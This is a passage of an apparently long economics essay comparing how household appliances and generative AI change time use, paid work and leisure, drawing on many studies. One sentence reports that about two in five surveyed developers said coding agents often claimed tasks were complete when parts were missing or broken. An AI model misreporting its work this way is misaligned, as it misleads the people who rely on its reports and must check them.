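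The washing machine also displaced laundresses and the commercial laundries that, by the 1920s, served almost every city neighbourhood. Housewives were unpaid, so buying a machine looked cheaper than paying a laundry every week. Poorer families had less paid help to lose, so the effect should differ by class, and in Britain it did. Scott and Pavlisa (2025), in *Labor-saving durables, women’s labor-force participation, and government macroeconomic policy*, summarise Gershuny's work on British diaries, which shows that middle-class women's housework rose substantially from the mid-1930s to the mid-1960s as servants disappeared. Working-class women's unpaid work fell substantially between 1950 and the early 1970s. The two groups converged, and an average across both would have hidden most of these changes.

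Housewives also took on errands, largely because of the car. Grocers, bakers and doctors had once come to the house. As more women learned to drive, businesses found they could stop delivering and have customers come to them. Cowan cites an estimate from 1974 that women spent about one working day a week on the road and in shops, up from less than two hours in the 1920s.

### Did appliances bring women into paid work?

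The remaining use of the saved time is paid work, and this is where economists disagree most. The best-known case for appliances is a model that Greenwood and colleagues published in 2005, in which each family chooses when to buy the new household equipment and whether the wife takes a job. When the economists entered the historical fall in appliance prices and the narrowing pay gap between men and women, the share of married women in the model who had a job or were looking for one rose by 51 percentage points. Cheaper appliances alone produced 28 of those points, and the narrower pay gap alone produced 10. The other 13 came from the two combined, because better pay attracts few women who cannot leave the housework.

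The simulation shows what cheaper appliances would do if families behaved as the model assumes. In the main version, the new equipment comes with a fixed and smaller number of hours of housework, so a family cannot choose to wash six times as often. The model also assumes that women do all the housework. In a version that allowed any amount of equipment and work, appliances still accounted for slightly more than half of the observed rise, so the fixed amounts do not explain the whole result. The data are a bigger worry. A footnote confirms that the paper's housework series, which falls from 58 hours to 18, comes from Lebergott.

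Ramey concludes that her estimates do not fit the story that spare time from housework led women to take jobs. Between 1900 and 1960, women's average time on home production fell by a little under six hours a week. The share of women with paid jobs rose from 20% to 41%, and employed women did about half as much at home as other women. If each group had kept its 1960 hours but only 20% of women had held jobs, the average would have been 46.5 hours, almost exactly the 1900 figure. The fall in housework could therefore be a result of women taking jobs, and is not evidence that the spare time came first.

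Comparing households that own appliances with households that don't has the same problem, because a wife's wages help pay for the machine. In a 1953 British survey that Scott and Pavlisa analysed, each extra £10 a wife earned was associated with a 0.19-point higher chance of owning a washing machine, compared with 0.08 points for each extra £10 her husband earned. A study can show that appliances cause employment only if something other than the family's wishes or income determines who gets the machine.

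In *The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation*, Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer (2010) looked for such a source of variation in the American censuses of 1960 and 1970. They used the share of single women in each state who owned an appliance to predict whether married women there owned one. Single women's participation did not rise during the decade, so their purchases should reflect local prices and supply, with little influence from a growing taste for paid work. They found that the spread of appliances raised married women's participation. In an earlier working paper, Coen-Pirani and colleagues attributed about a third of the decade's rise to appliances. According to Buttet and Dolar (2015), the effect came from washing machines, dryers and freezers. They also cite a study of the 1940s by Emanuela Cardia, who found that modern stoves and refrigerators had no significant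 effect on women's participation but helped women into professional jobs.

The method depends on single women's appliances having no other link to married women's jobs. Munro (2025), in *Reconsidering the relationship between home appliance ownership and married women’s labor supply*, tested this with Brazilian data from 1991 to 2010 and found an effect similar in size to the American one. She got the same result when she replaced washing machines with televisions. Televisions don't reduce housework, so the method was probably picking up something else about places where people buy more goods. A different approach, based on how many women worked as household servants, suggested that washing machines were linked to lower labor force participation among women.

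That link runs in the opposite direction from the American finding. Munro concludes that the evidence does not show that appliances raise married women's employment. Her television test covers only Brazil, but it casts doubt on the American result until someone repeats the test in the United States.

Government policy can also change who buys appliances. In 1951 a refrigerator in Britain cost about nine weeks' wages for a male manual worker, and a washing machine about five and a half. Post-war governments repeatedly added heavy sales taxes and credit restrictions to hold down consumer spending. Because these rules were not a response to women's employment, changes in them can help show whether appliances affected it. Scott and Pavlisa found that when governments eased the rules in the 1970s, appliance ownership rose substantially, and so did married women's share of household income. But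 equal pay legislation arrived in the same decade and may explain some of that rise in income share. The rules also covered the whole country, so there is no untaxed region to compare. Cavalcanti and Tavares (2008), in *Assessing the Engines of Liberation*, used differences in appliance prices across rich countries and attributed 10 to 15% of the rise in British women's labour force participation between 1975 and 1999 to cheaper appliances.

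The estimate for Peru is lower still. After the country opened to trade in the early 1990s, the price of imported refrigerators and washing machines fell by about 70% relative to average income. Women's labor force participation rose from 33% in 1993 to 56% in 2017. *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez-Cabrera, 2026) uses a model of the Peruvian economy to estimate that the price fall added 2.2 percentage points to women's participation, slightly less than a tenth of the actual rise. Appliance ownership and women's participation both grew faster in regions that already had good access to the water and electricity the machines need. This pattern supports the model, though those regions may also have had better job markets.

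*Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt* (Assaad and Ragab, 2026) compares married women's time use in 2023 with the appliances in their homes. Only owning a cooker was consistently associated with less housework. Assaad and Ragab found no way to separate cause from association, and the American approach didn't help because few single Egyptian women live alone. They also describe a 2021 study by Tewari and Wang, which found that a Chinese appliance rebate increased ownership, reduced housework and brought more women into the labour force. Studying a rebate is closer to an experiment than most of this research because the government, not the family, changes the price.

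The Center for Global Development's *What We Know About Decreasing Domestic Drudgery in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reviewed 25 experimental or near-experimental studies from the past 15 years and found no rigorous evidence on washing machines or dishwashers. It found much more evidence on electricity, with six of seven studies reporting that better supply reduced domestic work and all seven reporting that women spent more time on economic activities.

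Vidart (2024) argues in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* that electricity, besides running appliances, changed the jobs on offer. It raised the productivity and pay of skilled work that needed little physical strength, which drew educated women into the labour market. In her model, this accounts for a quarter of the rise in American women's participation between 1880 and 1940, while housework declines only slowly, as in the diaries. In the model in Lewis (2013), *The short-run and long-run effects of household technological change*, modernising the home has an uncertain effect on the mother's employment, but it leads families to invest more in their daughters' education, and the daughters later take jobs.

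Appliances probably contributed to the rise in women's employment, but the claim that they caused half of it rests on one model and a faulty series of housework data. Estimates based on observed price falls are nearer a tenth. Cowan argued that household technology facilitated the change but did not cause it. She wrote that most married women took jobs because they needed the money, and that machines let them work a double day without ruining their health.

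### Effort, enjoyment and health

Cowan's point about health concerns effort, which time diaries don't record. Greenwood and colleagues estimate that around 1890 the average American household carried 9,000 gallons of water and seven tons of coal around the home each year, or about 200 pounds of water and nearly 40 pounds of coal a day. Pipes and central heating removed almost all of this work. Individual appliances varied in how much effort they saved. An early home economist strapped a device for measuring metabolism to a student and found that she used more energy cleaning a carpet with a vacuum cleaner than with a stiff broom, though the vacuum cleaner got the carpet cleaner.

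It is harder to say whether the new mix of chores was more pleasant. Ramey and Francis (2009) reproduce a 1985 survey in which Americans rated activities from zero to ten. Laundry scored 4.8, cleaning the house 4.9 and paid work 7, so a woman who swapped an hour of laundry for an hour of paid work was doing something people generally liked more. But housewives between the 1920s and 1965 mainly cut back on cooking, which scored 6.6, and sewing, which scored 7.7. They spent more time on shopping for groceries (5.5) and paying bills (5.2). By these ratings, they gave up some of the more pleasant chores for less pleasant ones. Sewing in 1985 was mostly a hobby, so its score probably overstates how pleasant mending was in 1925, but cooking was also the favourite chore of farm wives in the 1920s.

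The health benefits are clearer for electricity and clean water than for any single appliance. In the review by the Center for Global Development, two of the electrification studies and two of the water supply studies found better health. The improvements in the water studies included fewer respiratory illnesses and less diarrhoea. Joshua Lewis has linked the spread of electricity through the rural United States to lower infant mortality. Electricity can protect infants in several ways, such as by pumping water and keeping food cold, so washing machines can account for only part of the reduction.

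Better health also saved time. Cowan notes that before vaccines and antibiotics, a child with measles could need a month of nursing, and a patient with pneumonia could need six months in bed. The woman of the house did the nursing, so a mother with a full-time job put her family at risk. Medicine may have done as much as any kitchen appliance to free some mothers for paid work.

### A century of leisure

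Ramey and Francis found that leisure among Americans aged 14 and over rose by only four or five hours a week between 1900 and 2005. They added up paid work, home production and schooling, and counted most of the time left after these, sleep and personal care as leisure. If appliances and other inventions had freed much time overall, leisure should have risen far more.

Most of the gain in leisure went to older people. People aged 65 and over had 14 more hours of leisure a week than in 1900. People aged 25 to 54 gained five hours by 1980 but had lost them by 2005. In that age group, women's extra hours of paid work offset the decline in men's. Young people worked much less, but school took up nearly all of the time this freed.

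Over a lifetime, an American born in 2000 can expect about 143,000 hours of leisure after age 14, compared with 96,000 for one born in 1890. Most of the increase comes from living longer, since leisure's share of that lifetime rose only from 23.5% to 25.6%.

These figures depend on what counts as leisure. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that it rose by four to nine hours a week between 1965 and 2003 alone, depending on the definition. Ramey and Francis found a smaller rise, partly because they count most childcare as work. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would bring abundant leisure within a century, and both estimates show he was wrong. Productivity did rise, by 820% between 1900 and 2005, but leisure grew by only 10%. People took most of the gain as goods, including bigger houses and cleaner clothes, which kept them busy at home.

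Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that gains of this kind could happen only once. Electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine transformed daily life within a few generations. A home can gain running water only once, and women's move from housework into paid jobs could raise output per person only while it lasted. Gordon thinks inventions since about 1970 have changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and information.

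The figures on effort support his argument, since a family can be relieved of carrying 200 pounds of water a day only once. Support from the figures on hours is weaker, because housework fell fastest between 1965 and 1975, after the first great wave of appliances. American adults still averaged 23 hours of home production a week in 2005, which leaves plenty of work for a later invention to take over. The one-time gain is also incomplete outside rich countries. In Peru, the share of households with a washing machine rose from 8% in 1993 to only 30% in 2017.

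## Time saved by AI at work

AI can shorten an employee's tasks without shortening her week, much as the washing machine did for housewives. Suppose an office worker drafts a report with a chatbot in one hour instead of two. If her contract fixes her hours, she works as long as before, and her output depends on whether she spends the spare hour writing a second report or reading the news. Most studies of AI at work measure only one or two of task time, working hours and output, so findings that seem to conflict are sometimes about different outcomes.

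### A large saving on a small part of the week

Trials on single tasks have found large time savings. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a 2023 experiment in which programmers finished a set exercise 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In an internal Google trial published a year later, engineers using AI took 21% less time per task. But such tasks fill only part of the working week, and many people who do them don't use AI.

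Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, write the effect on total output Y as a sum over all the tasks in the economy:

ΔY/Y = Σ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ

Here ωₜ is the share of all work that consists of task t, aₜ is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and gₜ is how much AI raises their productivity at it. If writing is 10% of all work, half of the people who write use AI, and AI makes them 30% more productive, total output rises by 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.30, or 1.5%. Between August 2025 and May 2026 the economists asked American workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. They called adoption "widespread but shallow". The adoption rate was above 20% for two in five tasks, but no task's rate was above 70%.

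The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports from the same survey that 39.2% of employed Americans used generative AI for work in a given week in spring 2026. Workers used AI in 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. If everyone, including AI users, works a 40-hour week, these percentages give the following hours.

| Hours a week, spring 2026 | AI user | Average worker |
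|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Same work without AI | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Time saved | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Saving as a share of the week | 5.5% | 2.2% |

AI therefore shortened the assisted work by about a quarter, saving the average worker ten minutes a day. The saving has grown slowly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, put it at 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024, when people mostly used chatbots of the GPT-4o generation. The saving also varies by occupation. Bick and colleagues estimated it at 3.5% for managers in early 2026 and 0.9% for personal care and service workers that spring.

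A government survey from March 2026 found very similar time savings. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 25% of workers who had used AI in the past week said it saved them less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 15% said three to four hours, and 15% said more than four hours. Another 10% said it saved no time, and 3% said they needed extra time. The average saving is about two hours, using the middle of each range and assuming six hours for the top group.

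Both surveys asked how many more hours people would have needed to do the same work without AI. The answers can be misleading when AI has changed how much work people do. Anna, the invented housewife who washes six loads a week, would truthfully report that her washing machine saves her 20 hours, although she spends as long on laundry as she did before she bought it.

### Time and output in Korea

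Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, avoided part of this problem by asking about time and output separately. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), they surveyed 5,512 Korean workers between 19 May and 17 June 2025, before the release of GPT-5. Respondents gave their total hours at work and the hours they actually worked, leaving out breaks and idle time. They picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how AI had changed the weekly time each one took. In a separate question, they estimated how much they now produced, taking their output before AI as 100.

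Just over half of workers (51.8%) had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had used it in the past week. The recent users saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, or 1.4% averaged across all workers. Around half of them saved little or nothing, while a small group saved more than 20%. Typically, about 70% of a user's savings came from a single task. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8% less time, and preparing teaching materials took 9.8% less. A few tasks took longer, mainly physical coordination and handling customer complaints. Workers with 20 years less experience saved about two percentage points more.

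The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, or practically zero. Suh and Oh also ran a regression that allowed for age, education, occupation and industry. If workers had spent all their saved time producing more, each 1% of time saved should have come with roughly 1% more output. The estimate was 0.000%, with a standard error of 0.162. This is compatible with workers turning up to about a third of the saved time into output. Errors in workers' estimates of the time they saved would also pull the result towards zero.

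Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as on-the-job leisure, meaning time at work spent not working. The correlation between time saved and output can't establish this alone. One worker might use AI to finish her usual reports early, which saves time but leaves her output unchanged. Another might write twice as many reports in her usual hours and report no time saved. Both have gained from AI, but in a sample of workers like them, time saved and output would be negatively correlated. If the sample also included some workers who gained on both counts and some who gained on neither, the correlation could easily be zero even though average output had risen.

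Among AI users, the share of work time spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. A 3.8% cut in active working time would free more than an hour, so leisure probably took up less than half of the time saved. Some of the rest may have gone to other tasks, which Suh and Oh say could also benefit workers if the new tasks are more fulfilling. Leisure doesn't explain why 36.1% of users said their output had fallen. Two-fifths of this group said they were not yet used to the tools.

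### Longer hours in American diaries

American time diaries seem to show the reverse. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used 124,385 one-day diaries kept between 2004 and 2023 by people outside the technology industry. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI by using language models to compare descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. They then compared occupations at the 25th percentile of exposure with those at the 75th.

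According to their December 2025 draft, that step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week over the whole period. The difference was about half as large when they looked only at changes within occupations. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the same step in exposure to generative AI was associated with an increase of 3.75 hours. People in the more exposed jobs had less leisure, and they cut back mostly on relaxing, socialising and travelling rather than on screen time.

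To explain why a labour-saving tool might lengthen the day, the economists use a model of pay by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A worker puts in effort e, and each unit of effort adds p to output. Output also depends on luck, with variance σ², so the employer can't infer effort exactly. The employer pays a fixed sum α plus a share β of output. In the simplest textbook version, with r for the worker's dislike of risk and c for how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, the best contract and the worker's response are

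β = p² / (p² + rcσ²) and e = βp/c

AI can raise effort by increasing p, the productivity of an hour of human work. If all the terms start at 1, the worker gets half of what she produces and her effort is ½. A 10% rise in p then increases her effort by about 20%, because each hour earns more and the employer also offers her a larger share. Jiang and colleagues found that both hours and wages rose with exposure to AI, as we would expect if AI raised p.

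AI can also lower σ² by helping the employer tell effort from luck. Halving σ² in the example raises effort from ½ to ⅔, even though an hour of work produces no more than before. The economists tested this using the sudden move to remote work in 2020. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more in those with greater exposure to AI monitoring technology.

Their remaining explanation for the longer hours is workers' weak bargaining power. People who get richer usually want more free time, so a worker who received most of the gain from AI might choose to work less. She has little chance to do so if a few employers dominate the local job market, or if competition forces her employer to pass the gain on to customers. Hours rose more in both situations. The formula above doesn't cover this effect because it assumes that a worker's wealth doesn't affect how much she works.

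An exposure score describes an occupation, so it can show whether jobs that AI might affect have changed differently from other jobs, but not whether anyone in them used AI. Bick and colleagues compared several such scores with actual use in 2025 and 2026. The best score explained only 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and a score by Michael Webb, also based on patents, explained 23%. One widely used score implied that 54% of receptionists would use AI, but 7.6% did. AI use also differs among workers in the same occupation, and detailed occupation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in who uses it.

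The size of the ChatGPT effect is another reason for caution. The diaries end in 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A year later, generative AI was saving the average American worker about 34 minutes a week, so it is hard to see how it had already added 3.75 hours in the more exposed jobs. Many exposed jobs are office jobs, where the pandemic and its aftermath also changed working hours. The increase was larger in regions where people searched for AI more often, which is some evidence for Jiang and colleagues' account. Their results for the earlier years concern prediction and monitoring software more than chatbots.

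### Hours and pay in Danish records

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most useful, including teaching, accounting and software development. The researchers matched each person's answers to official monthly data on earnings and hours up to December 2024, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model and few people used agents.

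AI users whose employers encouraged it earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. But users already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how users' and non-users' pay and hours had changed since November 2022. They found no difference, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result also held for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day, whose recorded hours should have fallen if they had gone home earlier.

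The exposure approach gives a similar result in Denmark. The 11 occupations accounted for about 20% of all hours worked both before and after chatbots arrived. A rise on the scale of the American estimate, roughly 9% of a 40-hour week, would probably have been visible. However, the two kinds of data may not capture the same hours, because a diary includes an evening spent answering emails at home, which an employer's records could easily miss.

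The savings were small. TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* reported that an April 2025 draft of the study estimated them at 2.8% of working time. Asked what they did with the time, 85% of users said they moved it to other tasks, about 30% said they spent more of it on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took longer breaks or more leisure. These answers don't support Imas's suggestion that the Danish workers may be taking their gains as on-the-job leisure.

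Humlum and Vestergaard's findings also conflict with the Korean results, and differences in method may explain some of the gap. Suh and Oh calculated leisure from workers' reports of their hours, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard asked people directly what they did with the spare time. Employees may be reluctant to say that they spend it on breaks. AI also creates some of the "other tasks" that people reported. About 8% of users had entirely new tasks because of chatbots, and the share was around 17% where employers promoted chatbot use. Of the new AI-related work, 35% was checking AI output or making sure that AI use followed the rules. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, largely from dealing with their students' use of AI.

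### Does AI intensify work?

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, watched people use AI at an American technology company with about 200 employees. They spent two days a week on site between April and December 2025 and held around 40 interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them, ITPro reports.

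Ranganathan and Ye concluded that AI consistently intensified work. Their article, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership as *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describes employees who worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day. A passage that Willison (2026) quotes under the same title describes people running several agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision) at once and reviving tasks they had long put off. Ranganathan and Ye call the study research in progress. It covers one company and has no comparison group, so it is better evidence of how AI can intensify work than of how often this happens.

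Firmer numbers come from a company that set its software developers a "2x" target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review. The average developer submitted 21 a month before the target and 43 in April 2026. Days with any recorded activity rose only from 14 to 15 a month. After developers adopted AI, the share of activity outside their normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Even these small increases overstate the extra time worked, because every additional pull request leaves a timestamp.

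By this count, output doubled while hours hardly changed, which is very different from the Korean result. But developers with a target for pull requests have a reason to submit more, smaller ones, and someone has to review them all. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers had become faster, but review time, bugs and incidents had all grown by several times as much.

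Results for programming also go out of date quickly. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed they had been faster. A follow-up in February 2026 found a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers, but METR called this "very weak evidence" because of how developers came to take part.

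### Agents in 2026

In surveys, people who use agents report much larger savings than people who use chatbots. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study published in November, technical staff who used coding agents reported a median saving of nine hours in the past week, four times the saving of the average American AI user that spring. The researchers also asked for examples of work that people had done only because they had an agent. Of the 44 usable answers, only one described work that would have been done anyway, but more slowly. As with Anna's six loads of washing, part of the nine hours is probably time that nobody would have spent on the work without an agent.

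AI use also took up other people's time. Of the 299 staff who answered the question, 55% had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. The nine-hour figure excludes this time because it covers only the time respondents saved or lost by using AI tools themselves.

Supervising AI agents is also work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 83% thought agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents both thought so and rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding. About two in five said agents often reported tasks as complete when parts were missing or broken. A developer can therefore save hours and still finish the day more tired, and measures of time saved would miss that tiredness.

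Agents can also run while their users do something else. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that the company's median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. The heaviest 1% of users ran about 71 agent-hours a day, with several agents working at once. Those hours don't measure time saved, just as a washing machine's running time doesn't, since nobody would have done 71 hours of work in a day by hand. The time that matters to the user is the time it takes to give instructions and check the results.

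Much of this evidence comes from programmers, who started using agents early and whose work leaves unusually detailed records. The national surveys include agent users but don't report them separately. Time saved rose from 1.4% to 2.2% of work hours, which may partly reflect agents but may equally reflect more people using chatbots.

### Who keeps the saved hour

A housewife was in effect her own employer, so when a machine saved her an hour, she could rest or spend it on cleaner clothes and better meals. Either way, her household kept the benefit. As Cowan described, her family's standards and the neighbours' opinions put pressure on her, but no employer had already paid for her time.

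An employee who finishes early can keep the time for leisure only while her manager doesn't notice or doesn't mind, because her employer has already paid for it. The monitoring that Jiang and colleagues describe would take that leisure away. It is also hard to get in jobs where output is easy to count, such as call-centre work, where the next customer is usually waiting when a call ends. Imas cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a software firm, who resolved 14 to 15% more problems an hour with an assistant based on an early version of GPT.

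Workers could also share in the gain through higher pay. In Denmark, 97.7% of AI users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, which matches official records. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who moved to a new occupation than for other employed people, but people often change occupation to get a raise. Imas also reports a study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024, which estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4% and found higher wages in the firms that adopted it. Most of that period was before ChatGPT, so much of the AI studied was of an older kind.

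It isn't clear that employers have benefited from the time saved either. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, published in 2026, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. But Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He sees this as a sign that AI is starting to raise productivity, though the national figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

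Sometimes the customer gains most. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, a non-generative AI that reads mammograms cut radiologists' readings by 44%, while screening found 29% more cancers. The hospitals saved staff time, and the patients got earlier diagnoses. Where firms compete hard, customers may also get lower prices or faster service, which would leave little of the gain for workers or shareholders.

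When AI saves one worker time, another may lose paid work. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of employed Americans said that AI now handled at least one task they used to pass to a coworker or contractor. Surveys of the time AI saves its users leave out the contractors who lose work to it, as laundresses did to the washing machine.

Among paid workers, freelancers are the most like the housewife because they can keep the time they save. A translator who charges by the page and uses AI to finish in half the time can take the afternoon off without asking anyone. She keeps that freedom only as long as her price holds, and competitors using the same tools could push it down.

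## Time saved by AI at home

People who save an hour at home can keep it, because no employer has paid for that time. People also use chatbots mostly for private matters. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, sorted about ten million conversations with Google's Gemini app and AI search from April 2026, and over 86% were unrelated to paid work. How much time chatbots could save at home depends on which chores they can shorten and how long people spend on those chores.

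### Which household tasks AI touches

Iscenko and colleagues used the categories of the American Time Use Survey, the government's time-diary study, to compare each activity's share of American AI conversations with its share of people's time outside work and sleep. Dealing with government and civic duties had a share of conversations almost twenty times its share of time. The ratio was more than seven for services such as banking and medical care, nearly six for education and nearly three for shopping. Around half of the questions about government business came outside office hours.

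Laundry, cleaning and cooking were among the most under-represented activities. People who asked about these chores mostly wanted help with planning. A chatbot can suggest a menu based on what is in the fridge, but someone still has to prepare the food. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says AI Will Help Handle Household Chores* cites Anthropic research suggesting that guidance from its chatbot Claude speeds up food preparation by 75%. That figure is plausible for deciding what to cook but hard to believe for the cooking itself.

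The number of conversations doesn't measure how much time people saved. Google's researchers can't see whether a user got the right answer, or finished sooner than they would have with a search engine. An upper limit on the time saved is easier to work out, because the Time Use Survey records how long people spend on each kind of task.

### The most time AI could free

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-1. Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives the latest figures, in average hours a day for 2025. The table below converts them to hours a week and separates work that mainly involves information from work that mainly involves physical effort.

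| Hours a week, Americans aged 15 and over | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, excluding travel | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Homework and research for courses | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Household finances, planning and organising | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Messages, banking, job search, children's schooling | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Tasks AI touches** | **5.5** | **6.4** | **4.6** |
| Cooking, washing up, laundry and cleaning | 8.9 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
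| Garden, repairs, vehicles and pets | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Other care of children and adults | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Travel for shopping, chores and care | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| **Tasks AI mostly leaves alone** | **18.8** | **22.4** | **15.5** |

(The totals come from unrounded figures, so they can differ slightly from the sum of the rows.)

If AI doubled the speed of everything in the first group, it would free half of 5.5 hours, or about 2 hours 45 minutes a week. Women would gain 3.2 hours and men 2.3. The average gain is less than half of what Mrs Verett saved on one load of laundry. Even if a chatbot did everything in the first group instantly, more than three-quarters of the work would remain.

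This limit is high because it assumes that a chatbot could halve all the time people spend in the supermarket and that everybody uses one. It also includes homework, which fails Reid's test for home production because students don't learn from homework that a chatbot does for them. Only 6.5% of people did any homework on an average day in 2025, and they spent more than three hours on it. Without homework, the limit falls to about two hours a week. Without grocery shopping as well, it falls to about an hour and 40 minutes.

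A government shutdown also stopped all data collection for the 2025 survey from 30 September to 11 November, according to PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time*. Those weeks fall in term time, so the homework figure may be a little low.

AI companies tend to start from a bigger number. When OpenAI launched Pulse, a version of ChatGPT that offers help without being asked, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote that the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025) reports that OpenAI designed Pulse to take on at least some of this work. By the survey's figures, most of that time goes on physical work.

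Google's researchers more cautiously assumed that AI saves between 0.5% and 5% of the 17.8 hours of household work each person does a week, or 5 to 53 minutes. They chose this range because they had no firm evidence on the real saving, so the figures are scenarios rather than findings.

### What browsing records show

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to measuring the time AI saves at home. It uses records from Comscore, a company that gives households free software and other incentives to let it log their browsing on home computers. The records cover more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024, and the main comparison uses 42,886 of them. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had opened ChatGPT on these computers. The share was 20.3% among high-income households and 13.3% among low-income ones, and the gap was growing.

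The economists had an AI model label about 160,000 websites by their main use. Google and Amazon counted as productive, Facebook and the streaming site Twitch as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. Productive uses included private tasks such as study, job hunting, shopping and looking up health information.

Simply comparing ChatGPT users with other people would be misleading, because someone who loses a job might start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. Like the economists who studied appliances and women's employment, Blank and colleagues needed an instrument, an outside source of variation in who adopted the technology. They used the share of browsing time each household spent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, on sites where ChatGPT can help with at least four of the five main activities. These sites include Wikipedia, the job site Indeed and the study site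 Quizlet. A household one standard deviation higher on this measure was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024.

They then estimated how adoption changed browsing between 2022 and 2024. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, stayed the same. Time on leisure sites rose by 151 log points. A log point is one hundredth of a natural logarithm, which is close to 1% for small changes but not for large ones. Here the multiple is

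e^1.512 ≈ 4.5

so a household that had spent two hours a week on leisure sites would now spend nine. Total browsing rose by 124 log points, or about 3.5 times.

These effects are very large for a website that took up 0.4% of browsing time at the end of 2024, and they come from a much smaller difference in the raw data. Households one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure increased their leisure browsing by about 4% more than others. The method attributes that whole difference to the extra 2.5 households in every hundred that adopted ChatGPT, which in effect multiplies the 4% by forty. It would also multiply any part of the 4% that had another cause.

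Students leaving school are one possible cause of the extra leisure browsing. Study sites count heavily in the 2021 measure, and students may well browse more for fun once they leave. However, the more exposed households showed no unusual trend in the year before ChatGPT's release, and their leisure browsing rose relative to other households' mainly in 2024, when adoption grew quickly. The economists also compared households of similar age and income in the same area, but it is still hard to rule out students as a cause.

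The estimates are also imprecise. The published test statistics imply a 95% range for leisure browsing of about 1.1 to 18 times the old level. For productive browsing, the central estimate is no change, but the range runs from less than half the old level to more than double.

If productive browsing didn't fall, the extra hours on leisure sites must have come from something the records leave out, such as phones, television, sleep or housework. A family that moved its evening viewing from the television to a laptop would appear to have gained leisure time even though its total hadn't changed.

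### From browsing time to efficiency

Productive time did not fall, so the claim that ChatGPT made people more efficient depends on a model. Schubert explains in UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* that people who spend more time online would normally spend some of the extra time on productive tasks. ChatGPT adopters spent none of it on them, so they were presumably finishing those tasks faster.

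To estimate what people would normally do, the economists looked at rainy periods, when people spend longer online. For each 1% increase in total browsing, productive browsing grew by 0.93% and leisure browsing by 1.37%. The ratio of the two is 0.68, so a 151-point rise in leisure should have come with a rise of about 102 points in productive browsing. The actual rise was one point. The model puts the gap down to efficiency:

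(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 0.678 × 1.512 − 0.011 = 1.014

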